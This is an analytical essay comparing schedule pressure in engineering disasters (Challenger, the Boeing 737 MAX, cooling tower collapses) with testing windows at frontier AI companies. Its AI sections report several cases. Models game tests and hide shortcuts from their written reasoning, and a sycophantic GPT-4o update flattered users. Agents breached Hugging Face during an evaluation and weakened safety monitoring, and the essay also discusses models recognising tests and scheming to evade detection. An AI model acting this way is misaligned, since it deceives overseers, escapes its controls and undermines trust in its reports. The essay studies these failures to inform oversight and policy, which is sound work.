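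A contractor normally bore the burden of proving that its booster was ready to fly, but that safeguard failed that evening. Lund testified that Thiokol had instead tried to prove that the booster would fail, and couldn't. The engineers' evidence was too weak. Hot gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and when Boisjoly was asked to quantify the danger, he didn't have the data. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that even a correct prediction would have been hard to prove, because five of the six joints held.

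In July 1985, after an O-ring eroded badly, NASA imposed a constraint that should have stopped further launches until someone dealt with the problem. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

The evidence that schedule pressure changed the decision that night is mostly indirect. Mulloy's remark shows that he was thinking about delays, and Boisjoly believed managers were under heavy pressure to launch. But the vice president who made the remark about hats said Marshall's comments made little difference to him. Press reports suggested the White House wanted the shuttle in orbit for the State of the Union address, but the commission questioned everyone involved under oath and found no evidence of outside pressure. It blamed the decision largely on poor communication, although its recommendations,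 which NASA reprinted in *Implementation of the Recommendations*, also refer to "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

### The case against a simple story of haste

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known alternative explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* is based on. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that the rules had allowed them to accept a growing danger. She had expected to find that they broke the rules to stay on schedule.

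The joint's designers had expected no O-ring erosion. After NASA found some on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers studied it and decided the O-ring still had enough safety margin. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the analysis and again judged the risk acceptable. Each flight that returned safely made the next decision easier. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. On her account, the managers didn't need special pressure that night to approve the launch, because the warning resembled problems they had accepted for years.

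The dates support Vaughan's account. Engineers began accepting erosion in 1981, when NASA flew the shuttle only twice, long before the flight rate strained the agency. The Presidential Commission similarly found that managers at NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the flaw, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. But the commission was less forgiving than Vaughan. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell their superiors.

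Vaughan thought the schedule still mattered, because the pressure to keep flying was so constant that people at NASA took it for granted when they decided which risks were acceptable. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. Waiting a few days for warmer weather would probably have saved Challenger's crew, but NASA would still have had a faulty joint and a habit of accepting it. To fix those, it would have had to stop flying and go back to the original standard.

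Seventeen years later NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, and the official inquiry blamed both causes. During launch in January 2003, foam from the fuel tank made a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing seven people. Foam had damaged shuttles so often that managers treated it as a maintenance problem. NASA was also trying to complete a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. After a large piece of foam came off in October 2002, managers kept flying and set the deadline for engineers to explain it after Columbia's planned return.

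### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed after six minutes, killing all 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). On both flights a single sensor gave a false reading, and a program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

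Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a fuel-efficient aircraft that its European rival Airbus had announced eight months earlier. Boeing promised airlines that existing 737 pilots wouldn't need simulator training. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017, more than five years after the launch, so development wasn't especially quick for an update to an existing aircraft. The pressure came from Airbus's lead and Boeing's promise to airlines.

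The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the main official source on the schedule's role, lists production pressure as one of five main problems. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) says the committee found that competition with Airbus led Boeing to make extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee also blamed flawed design criteria and wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would react.

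Two safeguards failed at Boeing. An aircraft shouldn't depend on a single sensor for a function that can crash it. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design. Boeing also didn't tell the FAA about an important test. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The company also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

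The FAA should have been a third safeguard. But some of the people checking the aircraft on its behalf were Boeing employees, and the committee found cases in which they didn't tell the agency about safety problems. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

Boeing said little about MCAS for reasons of money as much as time. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, and describing MCAS as an important new system could have led the FAA to require that training. An extra year of development would not have removed that incentive. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted one of them the following year.

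The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) says that staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor and the missing information in the manual, but they did not list the schedule. The two reports are compatible, because the Indonesian investigators described what was wrong with the aircraft and the flight, while the committee also asked why Boeing had built the aircraft that way, a question that leaves more room for judgement.

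The committee also heard from Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory where Boeing built the MAX. In 2018 he had urged the company to pause production because tired workers were making mistakes. His warning is good evidence of schedule pressure in the factory, but official investigators traced the crashes mainly to design, maintenance and the crews' response, not to hurried assembly.

### Concrete that needed more time

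The clearest official finding of rushed construction concerns a cooling tower at the Fengcheng power station in China. On 24 November 2016, part of the unfinished tower and its working platform collapsed, killing 73 people. Larson reported in *Power Magazine* soon afterwards that the builders had been working on a "100-day dash". In Zhou's *74 lives in one accident* (2016), observers suggested that the rush might have compromised safety, but the authorities had not yet found a cause.

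The official findings later confirmed much of this. According to the labour-rights group China Labour Bulletin (2020), a court found that the power station's owner, the contractor, the supervising firm and the builder had jointly started the 100-day drive, which markedly shortened the schedule. The State Council's investigators found that the time for building the tower's wall had fallen from 212 days to 110, and that nobody had assessed whether this was safe.

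Builders of such a tower pour concrete one ring at a time into moulds, called formwork, which must stay in place until the concrete can bear the weight above it. At Fengcheng, the crew removed the formwork too early. According to China Daily's *Investigation finds fault in fatal collapse* (2017), the contractor also failed to review the construction plan properly or to stop the removal. The court found that the crew had decided for itself when to remove the formwork. A crew that has to finish a ring sooner has less time to let the concrete harden, even if nobody orders a shortcut.

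A similar collapse killed 51 workers at Willow Island, West Virginia, on 27 April 1978. The scaffolding and hoists hung from concrete rings that the crew had just completed. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of Construction Failure of Reinforced Concrete Cooling Tower at Willow Island* (1982) found that the crew had attached them to the newest ring before it was strong enough, and that the scaffolding and hoists hadn't failed first.

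The investigators estimated the strength of that ring from samples of the same concrete. It had no strength until it set, after about six hours, and after 24 hours it could withstand 283 pounds per square inch (psi). If strength rose steadily in between, then after 20 hours, when the ring collapsed, it was

283 × (20 − 6)/(24 − 6) ≈ 220 psi

The ring below had two days to harden before the crew raised the scaffolding, but this ring had only one day. A strength test that morning could have warned them, but workers mentioned no such test between loosening the formwork and hoisting concrete when they described their daily routine to inspectors.

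The Bureau explained why the tower fell but didn't blame the schedule. A later analysis, *The Willow Island Collapse* (1985), linked the collapse to the schedule. The weather in the spring of 1978 was about as good for hardening concrete as it had been the previous autumn, but the crew was building faster, so it put loads on less mature concrete. More than half of the rings poured that spring rested on concrete about as immature as the ring that failed. The crew had taken a similar risk many times without an accident, which may have made the practice seem safe, much as earlier flights did at NASA.

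### Inquiries that found other causes

People often blame haste for a disaster when the official investigation doesn't. On 3 May 2021, an elevated section of Mexico City's Metro Line 12 collapsed under a train, killing 26 people. The *New York Times* reported that the city had rushed to finish the line in 2012, before its mayor left office. The Norwegian firm DNV, which the city hired to investigate, blamed bad construction. According to PBS's *Report blames poor welds for Mexico City subway collapse* (2021), workers had badly installed the steel studs that joined the concrete track bed to the beams beneath it. As a result, the bed and beams carried loads separately, and the structure developed fatigue cracks.

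ENR's *Multiple Construction Errors Contributed to Mexico Subway Collapse* (2021) reports that some studs still had ceramic rings around them, which welders should have removed. The welders might have left the rings on because they were hurried, or because they were badly trained and nobody checked their work. El American explains that DNV's second report covered only the immediate cause, and that DNV planned a third on the root cause. The city government rejected the third report in 2022, calling it biased. The claim that the schedule caused the collapse is plausible, but it is based on journalism rather than DNV's technical findings.

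Recent American investigations also point to causes other than haste. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. Factory staff told the US National Transportation Safety Board that they felt pressure to work too fast, but in its final report, in 2025, the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, investigated the 2021 collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, which killed 98 people. It found that the original design fell severely short of the required standards, that builders had departed from the drawings, and that corrosion had probably weakened the building further.

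### Why these cases can't give a rate

Investigations are most useful for showing how pressure affects an organisation. At both NASA and Boeing, some employees knew about the danger, but the people with authority to stop the launch or refuse to certify the aircraft lacked important facts. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to pass those facts on.

Hurried projects that end well rarely get an inquiry, so we can't tell from accident investigations how much hurry increases the risk of a disaster. Suppose investigators found serious schedule pressure in 80 percent of disasters. If 80 percent of successful projects were under the same pressure, the pressure would make no difference to the risk. If only half of successful projects were, hurried projects would be about four times as likely to end in disaster. Nobody has measured how many successful projects were hurried.

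Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who learned how an obscure historical conflict had ended judged that outcome more likely than people who didn't know, even when he asked them to ignore what they had learned. Investigators who already know which warning was right face the same problem. By the morning of Challenger's launch, NASA had been warned about the joint that later failed, and Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle itself, had raised concerns about ice on the launch pad. NASA launched anyway, and the ice played no part in the accident.

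Investigators can reduce this problem by examining decisions that didn't end in an accident. The commission looked at two flights planned for May 1986 that were to carry Centaur, a new rocket stage full of volatile fuel. The flights were launching planetary spacecraft, so missing the launch window would have meant waiting about a year. NASA had planned safety improvements for a later version of Centaur but, because of the rush, didn't approve them for these two flights. After Challenger, it set aside more than $75 million for improvements to both. The deadline had clearly affected a safety decision, but the commission couldn't say whether NASA's safety reviewers would have let the flights go ahead.

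## Testing time and safety failures at frontier AI companies

No failure at a frontier AI company has yet led to a public inquiry like the one into the Challenger disaster. Most of what outsiders know about haste at these companies comes from the companies themselves, the testers they let in, and employees who talk to journalists. There is good evidence that the models have been improving faster and that outside testers often get very little time with them. It is much less clear that this has made the models less safe.

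### How much faster the companies have become

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its next flagship, GPT-4o, 14 months later. The gaps then became much shorter. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, lists six OpenAI releases between September 2024 and November 2025 in its *Evaluation reports*, or about one every three months. GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

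Google has released numbered generations of Gemini at a steadier pace. Gemini 1 appeared in December 2023, Gemini 2 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 in November 2025. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and made it generally available on 13 October. Google also released versions in between, such as Gemini 2.5, so the trend depends on which releases one counts.

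These dates show how often OpenAI released models, not how long it took to develop them, so it may have spent as long on each model as before. Some releases are also small steps. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came 15 weeks after GPT-5. METR considered whether it might automate AI research or copy itself and operate out of control, and judged it a low-risk incremental improvement in both respects. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

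How fast models improve is a better measure of speed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

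The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the results of different analyses, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
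|---|---|
| Main analysis of index scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Without the latest unreleased models | about 1.7 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls when other developers' models are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

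Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR did not find that each model takes half as long to develop, although the report could be read that way. But faster improvement matters for testing even if development time stays the same. If a company releases a model every three months and its models start improving twice as fast, each release will contain twice as much new capability for testers to examine in the same amount of time.

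Other companies may not have accelerated as much. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI had automated some of the work. Acceleration is also becoming harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

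### How long testers get

The best-known evidence of shrinking testing windows is a Financial Times report from April 2025. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says the report found that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days with the new o3 model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester in its title. Another person told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

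OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In the Goel-Okumoto model, one week of testing is as good as 26 weeks if testers find faults 26 times as fast. Automation could plausibly achieve this speedup for tests a company already has, because computers can run thousands of them at once. It seems much less likely to work for dangers nobody has thought of, which people have to discover by exploring the AI model.

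The comparison with GPT-4 may also be unfair. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it said it had spent six months making the model safer, so that time may include repairs as well as tests. The change also began before o3. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had squeezed the main tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

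Three sources from 2026 provide more recent figures. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys the access companies give outside testers. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) is based on interviews with testers, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers the UK government's AI Security Institute.

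| Date | Model | Who tested it | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Testers working with OpenAI | Six months | Financial Times |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI's safety staff | One week for the main tests | Washington Post |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | One week, with an earlier version | METR |
| April 2025 | o3 | Staff and outside groups | Days | Financial Times |
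| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside testers | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Not named | Some outside testers | Days instead of weeks in some cases | Axios |
| September 2026 | New OpenAI and Anthropic models | AI Security Institute | No access, according to press reports | Kelly |

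The table shows that testing windows of about a week have been common since 2024, but it doesn't show a steady decline. Its rows mix company staff with outsiders, and testers who feel rushed are more likely than others to talk to a journalist. Some windows have also become longer. Charnock and colleagues found assessments that lasted more than 20 business days, and cite METR's work on GPT-5 as an example of improved access.

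The access was missing in September 2026 because the US government had asked developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, not because of haste. The government dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### What a short test misses

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. Such testers can run existing benchmarks and try known tricks, but they lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons.

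A hurried test therefore tends to make a model look less capable than it is. METR's tests of o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 are an example. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying that it had used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model act as an agent) and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. A company that uses such scores to choose a model's safeguards could choose ones that are too weak.

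This is a good argument for longer tests, but it rests on expert judgement. Nobody has given one group of testers a week with a model and a similar group a month, then compared how many dangers they found. Long windows also cause delay, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may keep changing a model during those 20 days, so the version it releases can differ from the one that outsiders examined.

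Testing time is also of little use without good access. Testers told Axios that several groups often have to share one connection to a model, with a usage limit that they reach before the testing period ends. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, had four months for a pilot project at OpenAI in 2026. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the project, which could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

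Better access to a model can partly make up for a short testing period. OpenAI says it has given outside groups early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the model's written reasoning. A tester who can see the reasoning may learn in a day why a model failed a task, which might take many more attempts with only the answers.

A long outside review with access to private data can reach different conclusions from a company's own. During its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR also examined the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR had both more time and far more private data than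 an ordinary tester, so we can't tell which mattered more.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Published accounts of failures can show whether extra time would have helped in particular cases. The most detailed is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o. The update had made the model flatter users, agree with their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

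The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like to be agreed with. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Large software releases can also combine changes that work well separately but cause problems together.

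OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before deployment, so the testers had no figures to support their concern. The company launched the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The repair was fast, but it couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

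OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a lack of time. Any connection to the shorter tests that the Financial Times had reported on two weeks earlier is an assumption. Running the same tests for another month would probably have changed nothing, because none of them measured sycophancy. A longer trial with users might even have strengthened the case for release, since they liked the update.

Extra time would have helped if OpenAI had used it to follow up the experts' doubts or to build the missing test. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on AI, but the release process didn't yet include their work. As at Morton Thiokol before Challenger's launch, the people with doubts were overruled because they couldn't prove the danger. A rule to delay releases over unexplained doubts would have addressed this more directly than a longer schedule, and OpenAI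 has since promised to block releases over such doubts if necessary.

### A penalty that Google applied by mistake

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is cheating, for example by altering the test for a program it was asked to repair.

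Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. The penalty had partly trained the model to stop writing about its shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

There is no evidence that anyone at Google was hurrying. Engineers make this kind of mistake more often when they are rushed, but they also make it when they have enough time. Checking the training set-up before the run would have taken only hours and might have caught the error.

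A longer test of the finished model might have been less useful. A model that has learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning looks more honest to testers who rely on that reasoning, however long they spend reading it. They would need to detect the shortcuts another way, such as by checking the files the model changed.

Apollo Research makes a related argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. To escape detection, a scheming model must be good at acting covertly and its reasoning must be obscure. Testers might catch it in an early version that is still clumsy or still writes down its intentions, but miss it in the final one. Apollo acknowledges that this depends on whether scheming is easier to detect during training. If it is, a week of testing halfway through training would be more useful than an extra week at the end.

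### Failures that happened before release

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026 during testing, so this breach is even harder to blame on a short final test. METR investigated the following month and found that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this failure, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote on X that a smart, misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the important barrier. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo stands to gain from this, since it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the timing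 of the breach supports its argument.

A longer test could even have made things worse, because if agents can escape from a test environment, each extra day gives them another chance. In Gan's terms, this is state hazard. More time before the test might have prevented the breach, if OpenAI had used it to secure the environment and make sure that somebody would notice an escape.

We don't know whether OpenAI skipped that work because it was in a hurry. Axios mentions the breach in an article about companies racing to get models to market, but doesn't report that a deadline caused it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A company can have inadequate safeguards because it is rushing, wants to save money, or underestimates its own models, and each cause needs a different remedy.

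By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. Later that month it described two more in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. It suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Without one, nobody can tell whether more time would have prevented the incidents. The count also doesn't show how OpenAI compares with its rivals, because they may monitor their agents less closely or disclose less.

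### Safeguards that improved between quick releases

Some safety measures have improved a lot while companies were releasing models quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, they needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

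The improvement is evidence that fast releases don't always weaken safety, but the institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Its example compares only two models, and others were much easier to break, so resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on how much work each company puts into its safeguards. Making a model take longer to break also doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because a newer model may give more dangerous help to someone who succeeds. And these safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, so they do little to stop an agent from misbehaving on its own, as OpenAI's did.

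OpenAI also made progress on sycophancy soon after the failed update, releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, a little over three months after it withdrew the update. In GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5, where lower is better. The improvement isn't surprising, because this is OpenAI's own test and the company had trained GPT-5 specifically to be less sycophantic. Even so, with a slower schedule users would have waited longer for the better model, just as browser users would wait longer for security repairs.

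In both examples, the companies knew about the problem and could measure it. Once a company has a test for a fault, it can train against it and check the result, and frequent releases get the improvement to users sooner. But the GPT-4o update failed on a quality that OpenAI wasn't yet testing before release. Quick releases could therefore improve safety against known dangers while leaving less time to discover new ones, and an average of published safety scores would mainly show the improvement.

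Companies may also test for more dangers than they used to. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on independent outside testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cyberattacks, and for harmful manipulation. But if testers have to cover three subjects instead of one in the same number of days, they may test each less thoroughly.

### What nobody has measured

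Nobody seems to have published a study that relates testing time or release intervals to safety results across many AI models. The available data are poor, because companies seldom say exactly when testing began and ended, how many people took part, or whether they tested the version they released. They also replace their safety tests as models become too capable for them, so a score from 2024 often can't be compared with one from 2026.

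There are also too few frontier models to study this reliably. If testing time had a moderate correlation of 0.3 with some measure of safety, a study would need about 85 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. OpenAI's six releases on METR's list, or even all the frontier models of one year, would be far too few.

A simple correlation between testing time and safety failures would be misleading anyway. A careful company will give testers more time with a model it expects to be dangerous, which would make long tests look harmful. A company with a large safety budget might both test longer and build better safeguards, which would make long tests look more useful than they are.

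The dispute over British testing in 2026 would be a weak test of whether longer testing windows prevent harm, although it was close to a natural experiment. The US government's request changed who could test new models for reasons that probably had little to do with how safe each model was, so researchers could compare models released while the request was in force with those released before and after. But that comparison would cover very few models, and the companies' own staff and other outsiders could still test them. The request also removed one tester entirely instead of giving all testers less time.

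A company could learn more by giving several equally skilled teams access to the same model for one, two, four or eight weeks and recording when each team found each serious problem. If nearly all the problems appeared in the first week, longer tests would add little, but if teams were still finding serious ones in the eighth, one week would clearly be too short. The company could use an older model it had already released, so the experiment wouldn't delay anything. The results would cover faults that testers can find, but not failures during training.

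### What incident reports could add

New laws will produce somewhat better data on failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. The public now mostly hears about failures that a company chose to disclose or a journalist discovered, and compulsory reports should reduce that bias.

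But the laws cover only severe incidents. California's definition includes deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and Google's mistaken penalty would almost certainly not qualify. The Hugging Face breach might not either, because nobody was injured and it began in an evaluation. Researchers who counted only reportable incidents could miss all three failures described here.

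Severe incidents are also likely to be rare, so it could take years to see a trend. California plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. These could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but readers won't be able to tell which model was involved or how long it had been tested.

The laws could fill this gap without revealing trade secrets. A regulator could record when internal and outside testing started and finished, how many testers took part, and which version they examined, then match these records to each model's later incidents. It could publish the results for groups of models instead of naming any company. It would also need the same records for models that had no incidents, for comparison.

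## Whether the same causes operate in frontier AI

Records like these would take years to build up. Until then, one way to judge whether haste makes AI models dangerous is to ask whether the causes of harm in other fields also operate at AI companies. The answer can differ between training, when developers adjust a model on huge amounts of data and reward the answers they want, and deployment, when people outside the company use it. Companies also use unreleased models in their own research, which belongs with training because it shapes the next model.

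The table covers the five ways speed could do harm and the two ways it could help. The last two columns are judgements rather than measurements.

| Mechanism | When it mattered in other fields | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short testing | Testers lost time and got no extra help, or the harm was rare | Partly | Yes, for unfamiliar dangers |
| Lower approval standards | A deadline arrived while reviewers still had doubts | Little sign of it | Possibly |
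| Cutting corners to win | A rival was close and the winner took most of the reward | Yes | Partly |
| Overlapping stages | People built on work that nobody had checked | Yes | Seldom |
| Hurried mistakes | The work was complex and people had no slack | Probably | Probably |
| Faster feedback (helps) | Faults were easy to see and repair | Sometimes | Yes, for visible faults |
| Smaller changes (helps) | Teams could test and undo each change separately | Mostly not | Partly |

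### What testing time buys

AI companies can make up for a short testing window better than most companies because they can run many copies of a model at once. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks and see no dangerous failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than that. But at that rate, a billion uses would still produce about 300,000 dangerous failures.

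The last column below assumes that each task takes an hour and that 1,000 copies run at once.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that could still occur in a billion uses | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 10 hours |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 4 days |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 6 weeks |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 340 years |

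Running ten times as many trials cuts the bound on the failure rate tenfold, and a company can do this by using ten times as many computers instead of testing for ten times as long. A week of testing therefore isn't obviously too short for failures that a computer can recognise. But no realistic amount of testing can rule out a failure that happens once in a billion uses.

These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1 percent of real uses are of a kind no test covers, and the model fails in 1 percent of those. Users would then see 100,000 failures in a billion uses, however many tests the company had run. People need time to think of the missing tests, so a short testing period does the most harm when the danger is unfamiliar.

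The model must also behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean results are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000, or three million failures in a billion uses. If it recognises every test, the results are worthless. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to detect such behaviour, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that this method is becoming less reliable because models have got better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

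Developers can test a model as often as they like during training, so a final deadline matters less, but it is hard to know what to measure. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He also says that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Many safety qualities are hard to quantify, so they could fall behind even if nobody shortens a test.

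### Doubts, rivals and unchecked models

Drug reviewers seem to have approved doubtful drugs because the deadline was fixed and refusing was harder than approving. AI companies set their own dates and can move them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It wants to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy. If it isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer. Anthropic has also held back general releases until it improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests.

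Deadlines probably matter more in deployment, where companies plan launches in advance, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A badly designed law could add to the deadline pressure. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or release that poses an unacceptable risk. If officials had only a fixed number of days to object before it went ahead, they could run out of time, as patent examiners do, and they would have to prove danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to before Challenger's launch. Requiring reviewers' approval first would avoid both problems, but could cause much longer delays.

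Competition is a closer match. Hill and Stein found that scientists cut projects short when a rival was likely and the winner took more of the credit. In the article about Anthropic's delay, Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Axios describes a growing consensus in the industry that no lab can risk slowing down alone. These are claims from people in the industry, and nobody has measured how much less careful competition makes companies. But neglecting the security of a training environment is unlikely to lose a company many sales, because customers can't see how well it was secured. Companies have more reason to fix the faults that customers can see in a finished product.

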